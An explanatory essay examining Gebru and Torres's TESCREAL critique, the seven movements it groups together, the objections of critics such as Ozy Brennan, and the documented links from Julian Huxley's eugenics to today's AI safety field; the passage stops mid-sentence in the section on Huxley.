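# The TESCREAL critique and the rationalist origins of AI safety

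## AI safety, the rationalist community and the word TESCREAL

AI safety is research and policy work on preventing harm from advanced AI systems, including harm that could result if people lost control of them. In the 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer, was among those who wrote most about the danger of losing control. His essays and web forum, LessWrong, drew together the rationalist community, whose name does not refer to the philosophical rationalism of Descartes or Leibniz. Many people who later worked on AI safety read him, argued with him or belonged to the same social circles.

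Since 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres have argued that this connection matters a great deal. They place the rationalists among seven movements, which they call the TESCREAL bundle after their initials: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They say the bundle helps explain why companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to match or exceed people across most intellectual tasks, and why other people fear that AGI will kill everyone. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from the institute Gebru runs, traces the goal of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century and treats talk of "safety" as a way for AGI's builders to evade accountability. This argument leads easily to the charge that AI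 safety is an ideology and not a science.

### What AI safety and AI ethics study

Safety researchers study how to train a system to do what its developers intend, how to find out before release whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and how people could still correct or switch off a system more capable than they are. Some worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

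AI ethics researchers start from systems already in use and study discrimination, labour exploitation and the concentration of power. In a 2023 public conversation with Torres, published by Truthdig as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru cited face recognition that leads to false accusations of crime, Kenyan workers traumatised by filtering ChatGPT's output, and companies that take artists' work as training data.

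The two fields partly overlap, since Gebru also thinks AGI is dangerous. She told students that trying to build it is "an inherently unsafe practice", according to The Stanford Daily's *Utopia for Whom?* (2023), and that AI should consist of "well-scoped, well-defined systems". An engineer might make the same point about any product, because nobody can properly test a system for safety if nobody has said what it is for. But she rejects the AI safety camp's picture of the danger, in which a superintelligent machine turns on its makers, and its claim to be the people who should prevent it.

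The rivalry grew as both camps sought the same journalists, lawmakers, funders and company staff. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that ten years earlier she could avoid people who talked about AI wiping out humanity, because they were on the fringe and many in the field laughed at them. That became impossible after funders who shared their concerns put money into the leading AI companies. "I kind of feel like they're actually preventing me from doing my job", she said.

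Two events in 2023 intensified the dispute. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Gebru and colleagues responded with a statement about exploited workers, synthetic text polluting the information people rely on, and the use of AI against refugees at borders. Then CNN asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, about Gebru's worries over language models. She had lost her job at Google over those worries. In her paraphrase, Hinton called them minuscule compared with his own.

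Gebru is a party to this dispute, so her history of it is not impartial. Safety researchers commonly reply that the two kinds of harm do not compete, and that outside audits or legal liability for developers would help with both. That may be true of policy, but it is harder to believe of news coverage, because one story on a newspaper's front page does displace another.

### The seven movements

The table lists the seven in the order of the acronym. Torres defined them all in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Most of the dates come from Globaia, which publishes a general reader's guide to Gebru and Torres's paper.

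| Movement | Central idea | Approximate date | Representative figure | Community or view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, mind and lifespan | Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957; the modern movement began in the late 1980s | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | A view, with some membership associations |
| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, through technology and free markets | 1988 | Max More, philosopher | Once an organised community; its institute closed in 2006 |
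| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring change too fast for people to comprehend, and may bring utopia | 1990s and early 2000s | Ray Kurzweil, inventor and author | Mainly a view |
| Cosmism (modern) | People should merge with machines, spread through space and re-engineer the universe | 2010 | Ben Goertzel, AI researcher | A view |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better with the help of probability theory and the study of bias | 2009 | Eliezer Yudkowsky | An organised community |
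| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good | 2011 | William MacAskill, philosopher | An organised community |
| Longtermism | Improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time | The word dates from 2017 | Toby Ord, philosopher | A view, held mostly among effective altruists |

Only the rationalists and the effective altruists form sizeable organised communities today. Rationalists have LessWrong, a cluster of blogs, a training centre and a close-knit social scene in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many share houses. Effective altruists have charities, conferences and a careers service, and much of their work concerns global poverty and farm animals. Researchers can survey and count the people in these communities and trace their funding. They cannot do that for cosmism, because the organisations that Globaia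 lists under it, such as Goertzel's SingularityNET, exist to develop AI and are not societies that a cosmist might join. Torres concedes in a Truthdig essay that extropianism is "mostly defunct" but keeps its letter in the acronym because it influenced later movements.

Even the definitions are in dispute. Torres treats extropianism as a particular group of people. In an interview for Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025), Torres called it the first organised modern transhumanist movement and described it as very libertarian, with Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* on its official reading list. In *The TESCREAL Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan, a critic of the acronym, defines extropianism as the belief that we should settle space and create or become many kinds of posthuman mind, and calls cosmism a near-synonym. The choice of definition affects what anyone can prove,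 because a historian can look up the members of a group with a mailing list, whereas people who have never heard of Max More may believe in settling space.

Torres told the Truthdig audience that rationalists see emotions as "sort of the enemy", and Gebru compared them to robots. This is a caricature, since Yudkowsky has argued in print that an emotion can be a rational response to a situation. An example Torres often uses is better supported. In a LessWrong post, Yudkowsky argued that one person suffering fifty years of torture would be better than an unimaginably large number of people each getting an eyelash in the eye. He reached this conclusion by simply adding up harms across people, a method many moral philosophers would resist.

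Longtermism needs the most care because people use the word for claims of very different strength. The table gives the mild version, and the strong version is that the far future outweighs nearly everything happening now. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defended the strong version in 2019, and Globaia quotes them as willing to ignore an action's effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years.

The strong claim rests on a multiplication that Torres's Truthdig essay quotes from Bostrom. Suppose the future could contain 10^52 digital lives, and that this estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right. Cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20, would then have an expected gain of 10^52 × 0.01 × 10^-20, or 10^30 lives. Bostrom's own figure is smaller, a hundred billion times a billion lives, but it supports the same conclusion. With numbers this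 large, almost any reduction in existential risk outweighs almost any good that someone could do for people alive today.

A person can accept the mild claim without accepting this arithmetic. Torres thinks the mild claim is stronger than it sounds, and told the Truthdig audience that even moderate longtermists accept a duty to colonise space and fill it with as many people as possible. Torres also said that caring about how climate change or nuclear waste, for example, will affect future generations does not make someone a longtermist.

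### Gebru and Torres

Gebru has three degrees from Stanford, works on algorithmic bias and co-founded Black in AI, a non-profit that supports Black researchers in the field. She co-led Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020. The Stanford Daily reports that Google fired her after she refused to withdraw an unpublished paper on the dangers of large language models, but Google said at the time that it had accepted her resignation. In 2021 she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose stated aim is to mitigate AI's harms.

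Gebru approached Torres about a paper because she was interested in eugenics. She said at the Truthdig event that she had not known what cosmism was until she and Torres read the first book on AGI, which Goertzel co-edited in 2007, and that Goertzel "wasn't super influential in my space". She was shocked to find such a direct link between transhumanism and the founding literature of AGI. But her remark can also be read as evidence against a close link, since a well-connected AI researcher had worked for years without encountering cosmism.

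Torres identified as a transhumanist, a longtermist and an effective altruist for about a decade, and wrote for the Future of Life Institute. Torres published an introductory book on existential risks in 2017 and a history of Western thinking about human extinction in 2023. Torres gave the Truthdig audience several reasons for leaving these movements. After reading scholars who were not white men, Torres found the techno-utopian vision impoverished, and after studying population ethics (the study of how to value the creation of new people), Torres found the arguments for longtermism weak. Torres had also read about utopian movements that turned violent, and noticed that many combined a vision of paradise with a broadly utilitarian willingness to let the end justify the means.

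Admirers believe this past gives Torres firsthand knowledge. Gebru relied on it because Torres knew the books and the people, while she reads this literature only when she must. *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), published in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, introduced Torres as an intellectual historian and a prominent public critic. Torres has also claimed a "moral obligation to educate people" as a former participant.

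Critics see Torres as a defector with a grievance. Someone using the pseudonym "Mark Fuentes" published an article called *Émile P. Torres's history of dishonesty and harassment*. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum linked to it, and a commenter there complained that nearly every major critical news piece on effective altruism quotes or links to Torres as a credible source. Torres rejects the article's accusations and, in a reply called *The "Mark Fuentes" Article Is Libelous*, describes being the target of two years of harassment, threats and defamation.

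The personal dispute should count more for some claims than for others. When Torres recalls what longtermists said in private, readers have to decide whether to trust Torres. But much of the historical case cites books, emails and forum posts, whose contents don't depend on who quotes them.

### How the word appeared

The argument is slightly older than the acronym. Torres edited a series for the news site Truthdig called *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, and its first instalment, on Bostrom and longtermism, appeared on 23 January 2023. Gebru said in her talk at Stanford on 15 February that AGI "has roots in first wave eugenics" and that both AGI and eugenics come with talk of utopia and apocalypse. The Stanford Daily's report on the talk mentions transhumanism but not TESCREAL.

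Torres announced the paper in a Twitter thread in March 2023, and on 15 June Truthdig published a long essay explaining the acronym. The academic journal First Monday published the paper in April 2024 as "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence". The word had therefore circulated for about a year before the public could read the finished argument, and Torres reported as early as June 2023 that several business and technology outlets had used or investigated it. The term is still in use. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) mentions a forthcoming entry by Torres in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia that links the bundle to all the frontier AI companies.

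The word TESCREAL began as an abbreviation. Gebru and Torres kept having to explain, for example, that Bostrom was a transhumanist who had taken part in the extropian movement, expected the singularity, had close ties to the rationalists and effective altruists, and helped found longtermism. Doing this for each person made their draft unmanageable. According to Torres's Truthdig essay, Torres proposed the acronym, but DAIR's *TESCREAL* page credits both authors.

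The same essay gives two different definitions of a "TESCREAList". It first defines the term as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of the seven ideologies. An effective altruist who gives to malaria charities and reads LessWrong could meet the second definition but would not meet the first.

### Three questions to keep apart

Gebru and Torres say that AGI, and the fear of it, came out of transhumanism and the movements around it. This history can be checked against old mailing lists, early papers and the founding documents of organisations, which may also show other origins. Gebru herself told the Truthdig audience that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, had not been part of the bundle, and that the present scene arose when machine-learning researchers like them joined with people who had been.

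A field can outgrow its founders, or keep their assumptions long after most of its members have forgotten where these came from. The useful evidence on whether the history still describes AI safety is recent: who funds the field, who works in it, what they say they believe, and what they publish.

The field's claims could be true even if the history is right and the old community still runs everything. Whether an advanced AI system escapes human control does not depend on who first worried about it. But most people cannot check the technical arguments themselves and have to decide whom to trust. For them, the history of the people making a claim may be a fair reason to ask for more evidence.

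## What Gebru and Torres argue, and the dispute over grouping seven movements

Gebru and Torres wanted to know why so many well-funded organisations treat AGI as the obvious next thing to build, when earlier attempts had largely failed and, in their view, had hurt people. According to Anuja Jaiswal's 2025 summary of their First Monday paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they looked for an ideology that could explain this persistence rather than attributing it to misguided optimism.

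### How they built the case

Gebru and Torres read what leading figures in the push for AGI had written, collected journalists' investigations into projects and the money connecting organisations, and drew on historians' work on eugenics and transhumanism. These sources suit a study of leaders. They can show what Bostrom thought or who donated to whom, but not how many people in a community agree with its best-known writers. Finding that out would require surveys or interviews with ordinary members.

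Gebru and Torres begin their history with eugenics, which they divide into two waves. The first started with Francis Galton, a Victorian scientist who wanted to improve the "human stock" by encouraging people with desirable traits to have children and preventing "unfit" people from having any. What they call the second wave emerged in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it seem possible to change human traits within a single generation. Its supporters say they have nothing to do with the discrimination of the first wave. Gebru and Torres doubt this and offer the seven movements as an example.

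Whether the second wave should be called "eugenics" depends largely on what made the first wave wrong. California sterilised people against their will from 1909 to 1979, whereas a transhumanist who wants a longer life or a better memory is choosing for herself. Readers who object mainly to the coercion will find the word misleading, but those who object mainly to ranking people by the quality of their traits may find it fair.

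### What Gebru and Torres say the movements share

Gebru and Torres first trace the seven movements to a common origin in transhumanism, and trace transhumanism to first-wave eugenics through Julian Huxley, a president of the British Eugenics Society. They also find "significant overlap" among the people involved today, and name Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, as members of several groups.

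Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* follows the paper closely and describes the bundle as largely "the same people wearing different hats". Its own lists of representative figures suggest a looser grouping. Of the 18 people listed, 13 appear under only one movement. Bostrom appears under four, Yudkowsky under three, and More, MacAskill and Ord under two each. Only Bostrom and Yudkowsky are listed under both one of the four older movements and rationalism, effective altruism or longtermism. The lists are selective, however. They put Goertzel under cosmism alone, for example, though Globaia elsewhere calls him a transhumanist who took part in extropianism.

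Some of the connections are financial. Peter Thiel, an investor whom Globaia lists as a rationalist, gave more than US$1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in DeepMind and co-founded two organisations that work on existential risk. This looks like a handful of very well-connected people rather than seven communities with the same membership.

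The movements also tell a similar story about the future, in which AGI brings either paradise or extinction. Gebru and Torres call this an eschatology, the theological term for beliefs about humanity's final fate. David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, wrote of a "cosmic rescue mission" to end suffering throughout the universe. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described "doom" as the default outcome if an AGI does not share human values, but he still thought people should build one that does.

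Gebru and Torres think the promise of paradise helps to justify building AGI, and that the threat of doom does too, because it gives the right people a reason to build it first. Musk fits this argument well, since he signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and founded his own AI company, xAI, three months later. Yudkowsky fits it poorly, because he concludes from the threat of doom that everybody should stop.

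Their harshest claim is that the discriminatory attitudes of first-wave eugenics are "pervasive" in these communities. They cite racist statements by prominent members and the communities' attention to IQ. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described a system for scoring people called PELTIV ("potential expected long-term instrumental value"), which the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in Oxford, had tested. A candidate with an average IQ of 100 would lose points, and only an IQ above 120 could earn them. According to Globaia, people working on poverty or climate change got low scores and people working on AI got the highest. Critics are right to find it revealing that a charity tried ranking people's usefulness partly by their intelligence. But one organisation's trial and quotations from leaders cannot establish that such attitudes are pervasive.

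Gebru and Torres's last point is the movements' influence, which comes mainly through rich backers. They name Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Altman, Marc Andreessen, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. They say that these current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. Globaia itemises only about US$1.5 billion, of which US$1 billion was pledged when OpenAI began and US$500 million was the stake that Bankman-Fried's companies bought in Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff. Globaia's list is a selection, so the larger total may be right, but what it counts as a contribution needs checking. For instance, it lists a US$5.16 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist funder, as money that went to xAI, but the grant went to the Center for AI Safety,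 a non-profit whose director advises xAI.

Influence is also an odd basis for grouping the seven movements. If they have powerful supporters, that is a reason to care about them, but it does not show that they belong together.

### The harms they attribute to the race

Gebru and Torres blame the pursuit of AGI for four kinds of harm to people today. The first comes from what they call unscoped systems, which have no defined task to test them against.

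Another is the use of resources. A company that wants a system to do everything trains very large models on datasets too large for anyone to check, which takes a great deal of energy. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images that developers used to train image generators, went offline in December 2023 after researchers found child sexual abuse material in it. The race can also deprive smaller projects of funding. The chief technology officer of Lesan AI, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, said investors had walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made the company obsolete, though large models do badly in those languages. This is one executive's account of his own company, so it cannot show how often this happens.

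Gebru and Torres also accuse companies building AGI of evading accountability by describing their models as thinking or sentient, which draws attention away from the people behind them. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers earned as little as US$1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI's filters.

The remaining harm, Gebru and Torres write, is that presenting AGI as a safety problem lets companies "describe themselves as 'AI safety' organizations safeguarding humanity's future" while they sell unsafe products and gather power.

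Some of these harms do not depend on anyone's belief in AGI. A company that only wanted to sell a better search engine could also underpay its contractors and train on unchecked images. The lack of a defined task and the talk of safety are more closely tied to AGI, since a company has to aim at something like AGI before it can promise to protect humanity from it.

### The argument in steps

Laid out in order, the case runs roughly as follows:

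1. First-wave eugenicists ranked people by supposed fitness, especially intelligence, and wanted to create better human beings.
2. Transhumanists kept this aim but replaced control over reproduction with new technology.
3. The other six movements grew out of transhumanism, share leading members with it, and keep its vision of utopia and its high regard for intelligence.
4. People from these movements popularised the goal of AGI and founded or funded the companies that pursue it.
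5. Therefore ideologies descended from eugenics drive the race to build AGI.
6. Engineers can test a system for safety only if they know what it is for.
7. An AGI has no defined task.
8. Therefore nobody can properly test an AGI for safety, and the attempt to build one is inherently unsafe.
9. The attempt already harms people, and marginalised groups most of all, while talk of safety helps companies to avoid blame.
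10. Therefore researchers should give up AGI and build systems with well-defined tasks.

The first five steps are about history and the next three are about engineering. The final recommendation depends only on the engineering and the harms, so it would stand even if the historical claims were false. Gebru and Torres use the history to explain why people pursue a goal that in their view makes no sense as engineering, and why, they argue, the resulting systems hurt the groups that eugenicists despised.

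The historical half of the argument doesn't fully support its conclusion, because people from a movement may found a company for reasons of their own, and the company may later carry on for different reasons. Torres grants in Truthdig that Microsoft and Google "are of course driven by the profit motive", but calls the TESCREAL bundle "no less integral". AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* gives a more commercial account, in which companies such as OpenAI seized on the term "AGI" in the 2010s as shorthand for a machine that would rival and then surpass human intelligence, and later made it central to their marketing.

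Both accounts can be true of different years. Nobody was making much money from AGI in 2015, and Altman, quoted by Religion News Service, has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Belief seems to explain the founding better. By 2023, when Microsoft was reportedly investing US$10 billion in OpenAI, the company no longer needed backers who believed in a posthuman future, because it could rely on those who wanted a return.

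Gebru and Torres concede that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews", and that many people in the field may not know how close they are to them. Globaia reads the claim as being about the people who set the goals and fund the work. The concession makes the argument more plausible, since most engineers have never heard of extropianism, but also harder to test. A survey that found no transhumanists among a company's engineers would not count against it, so the evidence has to come from the decisions of a few leaders and funders, who rarely explain their reasons in full.

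### Testing a system with no defined task

Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can write a list of tests that would show an AGI is safe for its purpose. An engineer can write one for a lift because she knows how much weight it has to carry, how fast it runs and what would count as a failure.

Existing definitions of AGI support Gebru and Torres's argument. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, describe "a universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment". Peter Voss, who claims to have helped coin the term, has in mind a computer that matches the mental abilities of a smart, well-educated human. A tester could use OpenAI's or Voss's definition to measure how capable a system is, but neither specifies which uses to check for harm.

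Gebru and Torres's example is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised as able to summarise academic papers, solve maths problems "and more". Meta withdrew the public demo after three days because users got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense about subjects including crushed glass and antisemitism. Meta's engineers had no way to test "and more", whereas they could have tested a tool that only summarised chemistry papers by comparing its summaries with the papers.

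Taken literally, the premise rules out too much. A laptop has no single task either, and medical schools qualify doctors without examining them on every patient they will meet. Testers can also look for particular dangers in a system whose uses they cannot list, for example by checking whether a model gives real help to someone building a weapon. But each test covers only one danger, so a model that passes a hundred of them may still fail in a use that no tester thought of. Such a failure becomes likelier as the company encourages more uses. The premise therefore holds only in a more modest form, that nobody can give a general guarantee of safety for a system meant to do anything.

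People with no interest in eugenics can accept that modest premise. The position paper *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reaches a similar recommendation by asking what makes a research goal scientifically and socially worthwhile. It urges researchers to be specific about their goals, to pursue several worthwhile ones, and to bring in more disciplines and communities. Yudkowsky could accept the premise too, since he thinks nobody currently knows how to build an AGI that will not kill everyone. But he worries that the makers of an AGI will lose control of it, while Gebru worries about what an untestable product does to the people who use it or are subject to its decisions.

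### From the AGI race to AI safety

The paper mainly criticizes the race to build AGI, and it discusses AI safety chiefly as language that companies use to defend themselves. Torres went further in the Truthdig essay, writing that longtermists "pioneered the field of 'AI safety'" to ensure that AGI turns out to be a "God" and not a "demon".

Other writers applied the argument to AI safety as a whole. *Views on AI aren't binary* appeared in December 2023, four months before First Monday published Gebru and Torres's paper. It describes the dispute between researchers in AI ethics and those in alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. By its account, some ethics researchers had traced all alignment concerns to eugenics, and some held that the influence of the TESCREAL ideologies undermines the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of alignment work.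 *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper about anti-Blackness, presents Gebru and Torres's work as an account of the roots of the AI safety movement itself, and argues that the TESCREAL utopia leaves out Black and other marginalised people.

To extend the argument about AGI in this way, one must also show that today's safety researchers are still working towards the utopia Torres describes, and that their field's origins should lower our confidence in their findings.

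The grouping also includes people who want different things. The charge that safety talk is a cover fits a company that builds AGI while calling itself humanity's guardian, but not a campaigner who has no product and asks governments to stop AGI development. According to Ozy Brennan's essay *The TESCREAL Bungle*, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which puts Torres close to Yudkowsky on policy. The charge is harder to judge for a safety researcher at an AGI company, whose work may both prevent harm and help the company sell its next model as safe.

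### Shared assumptions, opposite aims

Brennan, who is a rationalist, accepts part of the case. Brennan writes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen, though they disagree, both assume that human minds are not special, that AI will do much to shape the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Outsiders can miss these assumptions because the people who hold them seldom state them. Brennan compares them to the shared assumptions of liberal democracy. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats, who seem to agree on nothing, both believe in voting, free criticism of rulers and equal laws.

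Brennan objects that Torres mistakes the shared background of a conversation for a creed that everyone in it holds. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI and still reject transhumanism. Yudkowsky and Andreessen also want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite halt to AI research, while Andreessen thinks that people who push for delay are responsible for the deaths of sick and hungry people whom AI could have saved.

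Torres answers that these are quarrels between "family members who share most everything else". Torres also places effective accelerationism (e/acc) in this family, although it has no letter in the acronym. E/acc promotes fast, unregulated AI development, and its founders meant it to counter and mock effective altruism. But Torres told Religion News Service that the two movements differ only on timing, since both want to settle space and build a civilisation across many galaxies.

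In 2026 Brennan described a deeper disagreement to the same outlet. Andreessen, Brennan said, expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many AI safety advocates expect it either to kill everyone or to build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure around the sun in which people would live as immortals. This is hard to reconcile with Brennan's own essay, which lists the belief that the future will soon get very strange among the assumptions the two men share. Torres can also quote Andreessen on "curing all diseases" and "achieving interstellar travel", and for a while in 2023 Andreessen's Twitter profile described him as a "TESCREAList". Brennan does concede a resemblance, saying that "the thing Lutherans hate the most is a different kind of Lutheran" and that many rationalists dislike Andreessen because his views are so close to theirs.

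The family comparison is useful for history, because a shared past explains what relatives fight about, but it is much less useful for predicting what members of the seven movements will support. After someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's home in April 2026, Yudkowsky condemned the attack and put some of the blame on the accelerationists, while Andreessen blamed preachers of an "apocalypse cult". A lawmaker who knew only that both men were TESCREALists could not tell that Yudkowsky wanted AI development to stop and Andreessen did not.

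The two sides also disagree about what extinction means. Torres says that even in the best outcome of the AGI race, our species would be "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated", because posthumans would take our place. Brennan calls Yudkowsky one of the most "anti-death" people they have ever met, and believes that an upload (a mind copied onto a computer) with Brennan's memories, personality and preferences would still be Brennan. This is a disagreement about what makes someone the same person over time, which archival evidence can't settle.

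### Is the bundle dangerous?

The grouping matters most to Torres's argument that the bundle is dangerous. Torres reasons that someone who expects a utopia of almost unlimited value could justify almost anything to protect it. When asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky replied that there should be enough survivors to form "a viable reproductive population", so that humanity would still have a chance of reaching the stars.

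Brennan replies that Yudkowsky was defending an international treaty that states could enforce with military strikes, even against a nuclear power, and that governments have weighed such risks since 1945. Torres's own moratorium would presumably need enforcing too. This is a fair point against Torres, but showing that others are in a similar position does not make Yudkowsky's answer any less alarming.

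Torres quotes strange thought experiments, but Brennan says that repugnant cases are common in analytic moral philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking universities, and that ethicists mostly ignore their own conclusions outside the classroom. Brennan admits that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of theirs, and that any danger comes from this. But Brennan finds little evidence that they have acted on the conclusions Torres fears. 80,000 Hours, effective altruism's careers service, has consistently advised people against taking harmful jobs.

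Brennan also argues that people work on AI risk because they think AGI is coming soon and the danger is large, not because of a tiny chance of saving an astronomical number of future lives. Estimates that Gebru and Torres collected support Brennan here. According to Globaia, some leading figures put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 16 to 20 per cent or more. If such a catastrophe killed everyone, a 16 per cent chance of it would mean an expected loss of about 1.3 billion of the eight billion people now alive. Anyone who believed that estimate would have reason enough to worry without counting future people. The estimate may well be wrong, but that is a dispute about AI that longtermist ethics cannot settle.

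### Conspiracy, cosmists and selective history

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, object to the grouping from the left. In their 2023 essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, they accused the movements' critics of combining philosophies with contradictory tenets and blaming a cabal of Silicon Valley elites for spreading them. They also argued that the left needs its own futurism. They criticized the acronym again in 2025 on the Bungacast podcast episode *Are we living in fast times?*

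Some of the doctrines conflict. Extropians wanted free individuals and markets to steer the future and distrusted governments, whereas Yudkowsky, once an active extropian, now wants governments to halt AI research by treaty. But incompatible doctrines can have a shared origin, as Catholicism and Lutheranism do, so the conflict counts against a single TESCREAL worldview but not against a common history.

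The charge of conspiracy is harder to sustain. A conspiracy theory usually supposes secret coordination, but Gebru and Torres rely on published books and press reports about investments and grants. Hughes and Sennesh also wrote ten months before the paper appeared, so they could not have weighed its evidence. Torres's journalism gives the charge more support. The Truthdig essay ends by warning that these ideologies have "infiltrated the highest echelons of power", which suggests secrecy even though the rich people it describes state their beliefs in public.

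Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made a simpler objection on the podcast The Bayesian Conspiracy in December 2024. He said he had never met a cosmist, though the critique implied that he was great friends with them. His experience fits Globaia's lists, where cosmism has one representative, Goertzel. Torres could reasonably answer that Goertzel still matters to the history of AGI, because he popularised the term and a writer can influence a field without having followers. But that would not support Torres's claim that the communities around each letter "have always overlapped considerably", since cosmism has hardly any community to overlap with.

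Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University who works on AI, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is "highly polemical" and "ignores many other strands in the history of AI". He added that scholars have seldom engaged with it seriously because Gebru and Torres use social media to attack anyone who disagrees. Torres replied that the idea is relatively new and increasingly used. Torres said that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that people have good reason to be upset about a movement so dangerous, powerful and often racist.

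That answers the complaint about tone, but the complaint about selection matters more, and Globaia's own timeline gives it some support. The 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched AI as a field already aimed at machines capable of "the most advanced human thought activities". Huxley published his essay on transhumanism two years later, and the Extropy Institute did not open until 1988. So the ambition to build a generally intelligent machine is older than any organised part of the bundle. Gebru and Torres can reply that the early promises failed, that researchers avoided talk of general intelligence for decades, and that people around Goertzel revived it. This is a good reply, but it narrows their thesis, because the bundle would then explain only the goal's revival and not its origin.

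### What would make the bundle more than a list

A historian who looks for resemblances among seven movements will find some. To show that the seven form a unit, Gebru and Torres would need evidence from a test that the grouping could have failed.

Shared membership is the easiest connection to check. Suppose 1,000 of a city's 100,000 technology workers are rationalists and 2,000 are effective altruists. If the two movements were unrelated, about 20 people would belong to both by chance. An overlap of 200 would show a real connection. Researchers could repeat the count for each pair of movements that has members to count. Founders and donors are a poor sample, because people become prominent partly by moving between groups.

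Surveys could test whether the bundle is a worldview. If it is, people who accept one of its ideas about life extension, space settlement, AI risk or the far future should be more likely to accept the others. The survey would need a comparison group of similar age, education and occupation, because if programmers who have never visited LessWrong give the same pattern of answers, the pattern comes from being a programmer.

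Evidence about leaders would have to show that their opinions affected their decisions. Altman's remark about Yudkowsky is useful because it connects Yudkowsky's influence to a particular decision. A case where a company's leaders gave up profit for the sake of a posthuman future would be better evidence, since commercial motives would not explain that choice.

Finally, the bundle needs a rule for who belongs to it. Torres's looser definition includes anyone with links to two of the seven movements, and Torres also counts e/acc, which is not one of the seven. Gebru has said that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were not part of the bundle, though Hinton is as alarmed about AI as many people in it. She and Torres would have to explain why they exclude Hinton but include Andreessen, and how Hinton came to share the bundle's fear of AI without sharing its ideology.

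## What the written record shows about the origins of AI safety

Gebru and Torres's history depends on a chain of people. Julian Huxley connects British eugenics to transhumanism, the Extropians connect transhumanism to Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and those two connect it to today's safety researchers and AI companies. Most of these people wrote a great deal, much of it with dates, so readers can check each link.

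Each link in the table has one of three grades. "Well documented" means that papers from the time show people meeting, reading or paying one another, and that nobody involved seriously disputes the link. "Partial" means that the contact was indirect or that its effect is uncertain. "Weak" means that the main evidence is a resemblance between ideas.

| Link | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| British eugenics to Huxley's transhumanism | Huxley's books, lectures and office in the Eugenics Society | Well documented |
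| Huxley to the Extropians | A magazine glossary of 1991 and a reading list of 1990 | Partial |
| The Extropians to Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Robin Hanson | The mailing list and Bostrom's own history of it | Well documented |
| Those three to the Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and LessWrong | Founding records | Well documented |
| The Singularity Institute to DeepMind and OpenAI | Thiel's investment and a statement by Altman | Partial: the contact is clear, the effect less so |
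| The same circle to technical safety research | Citations and acknowledgements | Partial |
| British eugenics to the fear of losing control of AI | Resemblance | Weak |

### Huxley's eugenics and his essay of 1957

Huxley (1887–1975) was an evolutionary biologist, a popular science writer and the first director-general of UNESCO. He supported eugenics from his student days at Oxford. In *The Science of Life* (1929), he and his co-authors, H. G. Wells and Wells's son, blamed "pockets of evil germ-plasm" for much vice, disease and pauperism, according to *'More evolved than you'*, a paper on evolutionary spirituality. In *Eugenics and Society*, his 1936 Galton Lecture to the Eugenics Society, he compared twins' intelligence test scores and discussed how far a shared environment made them alike. He was the society's president from 1959 to 1962, after writing the essay for which transhumanists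 remember him.

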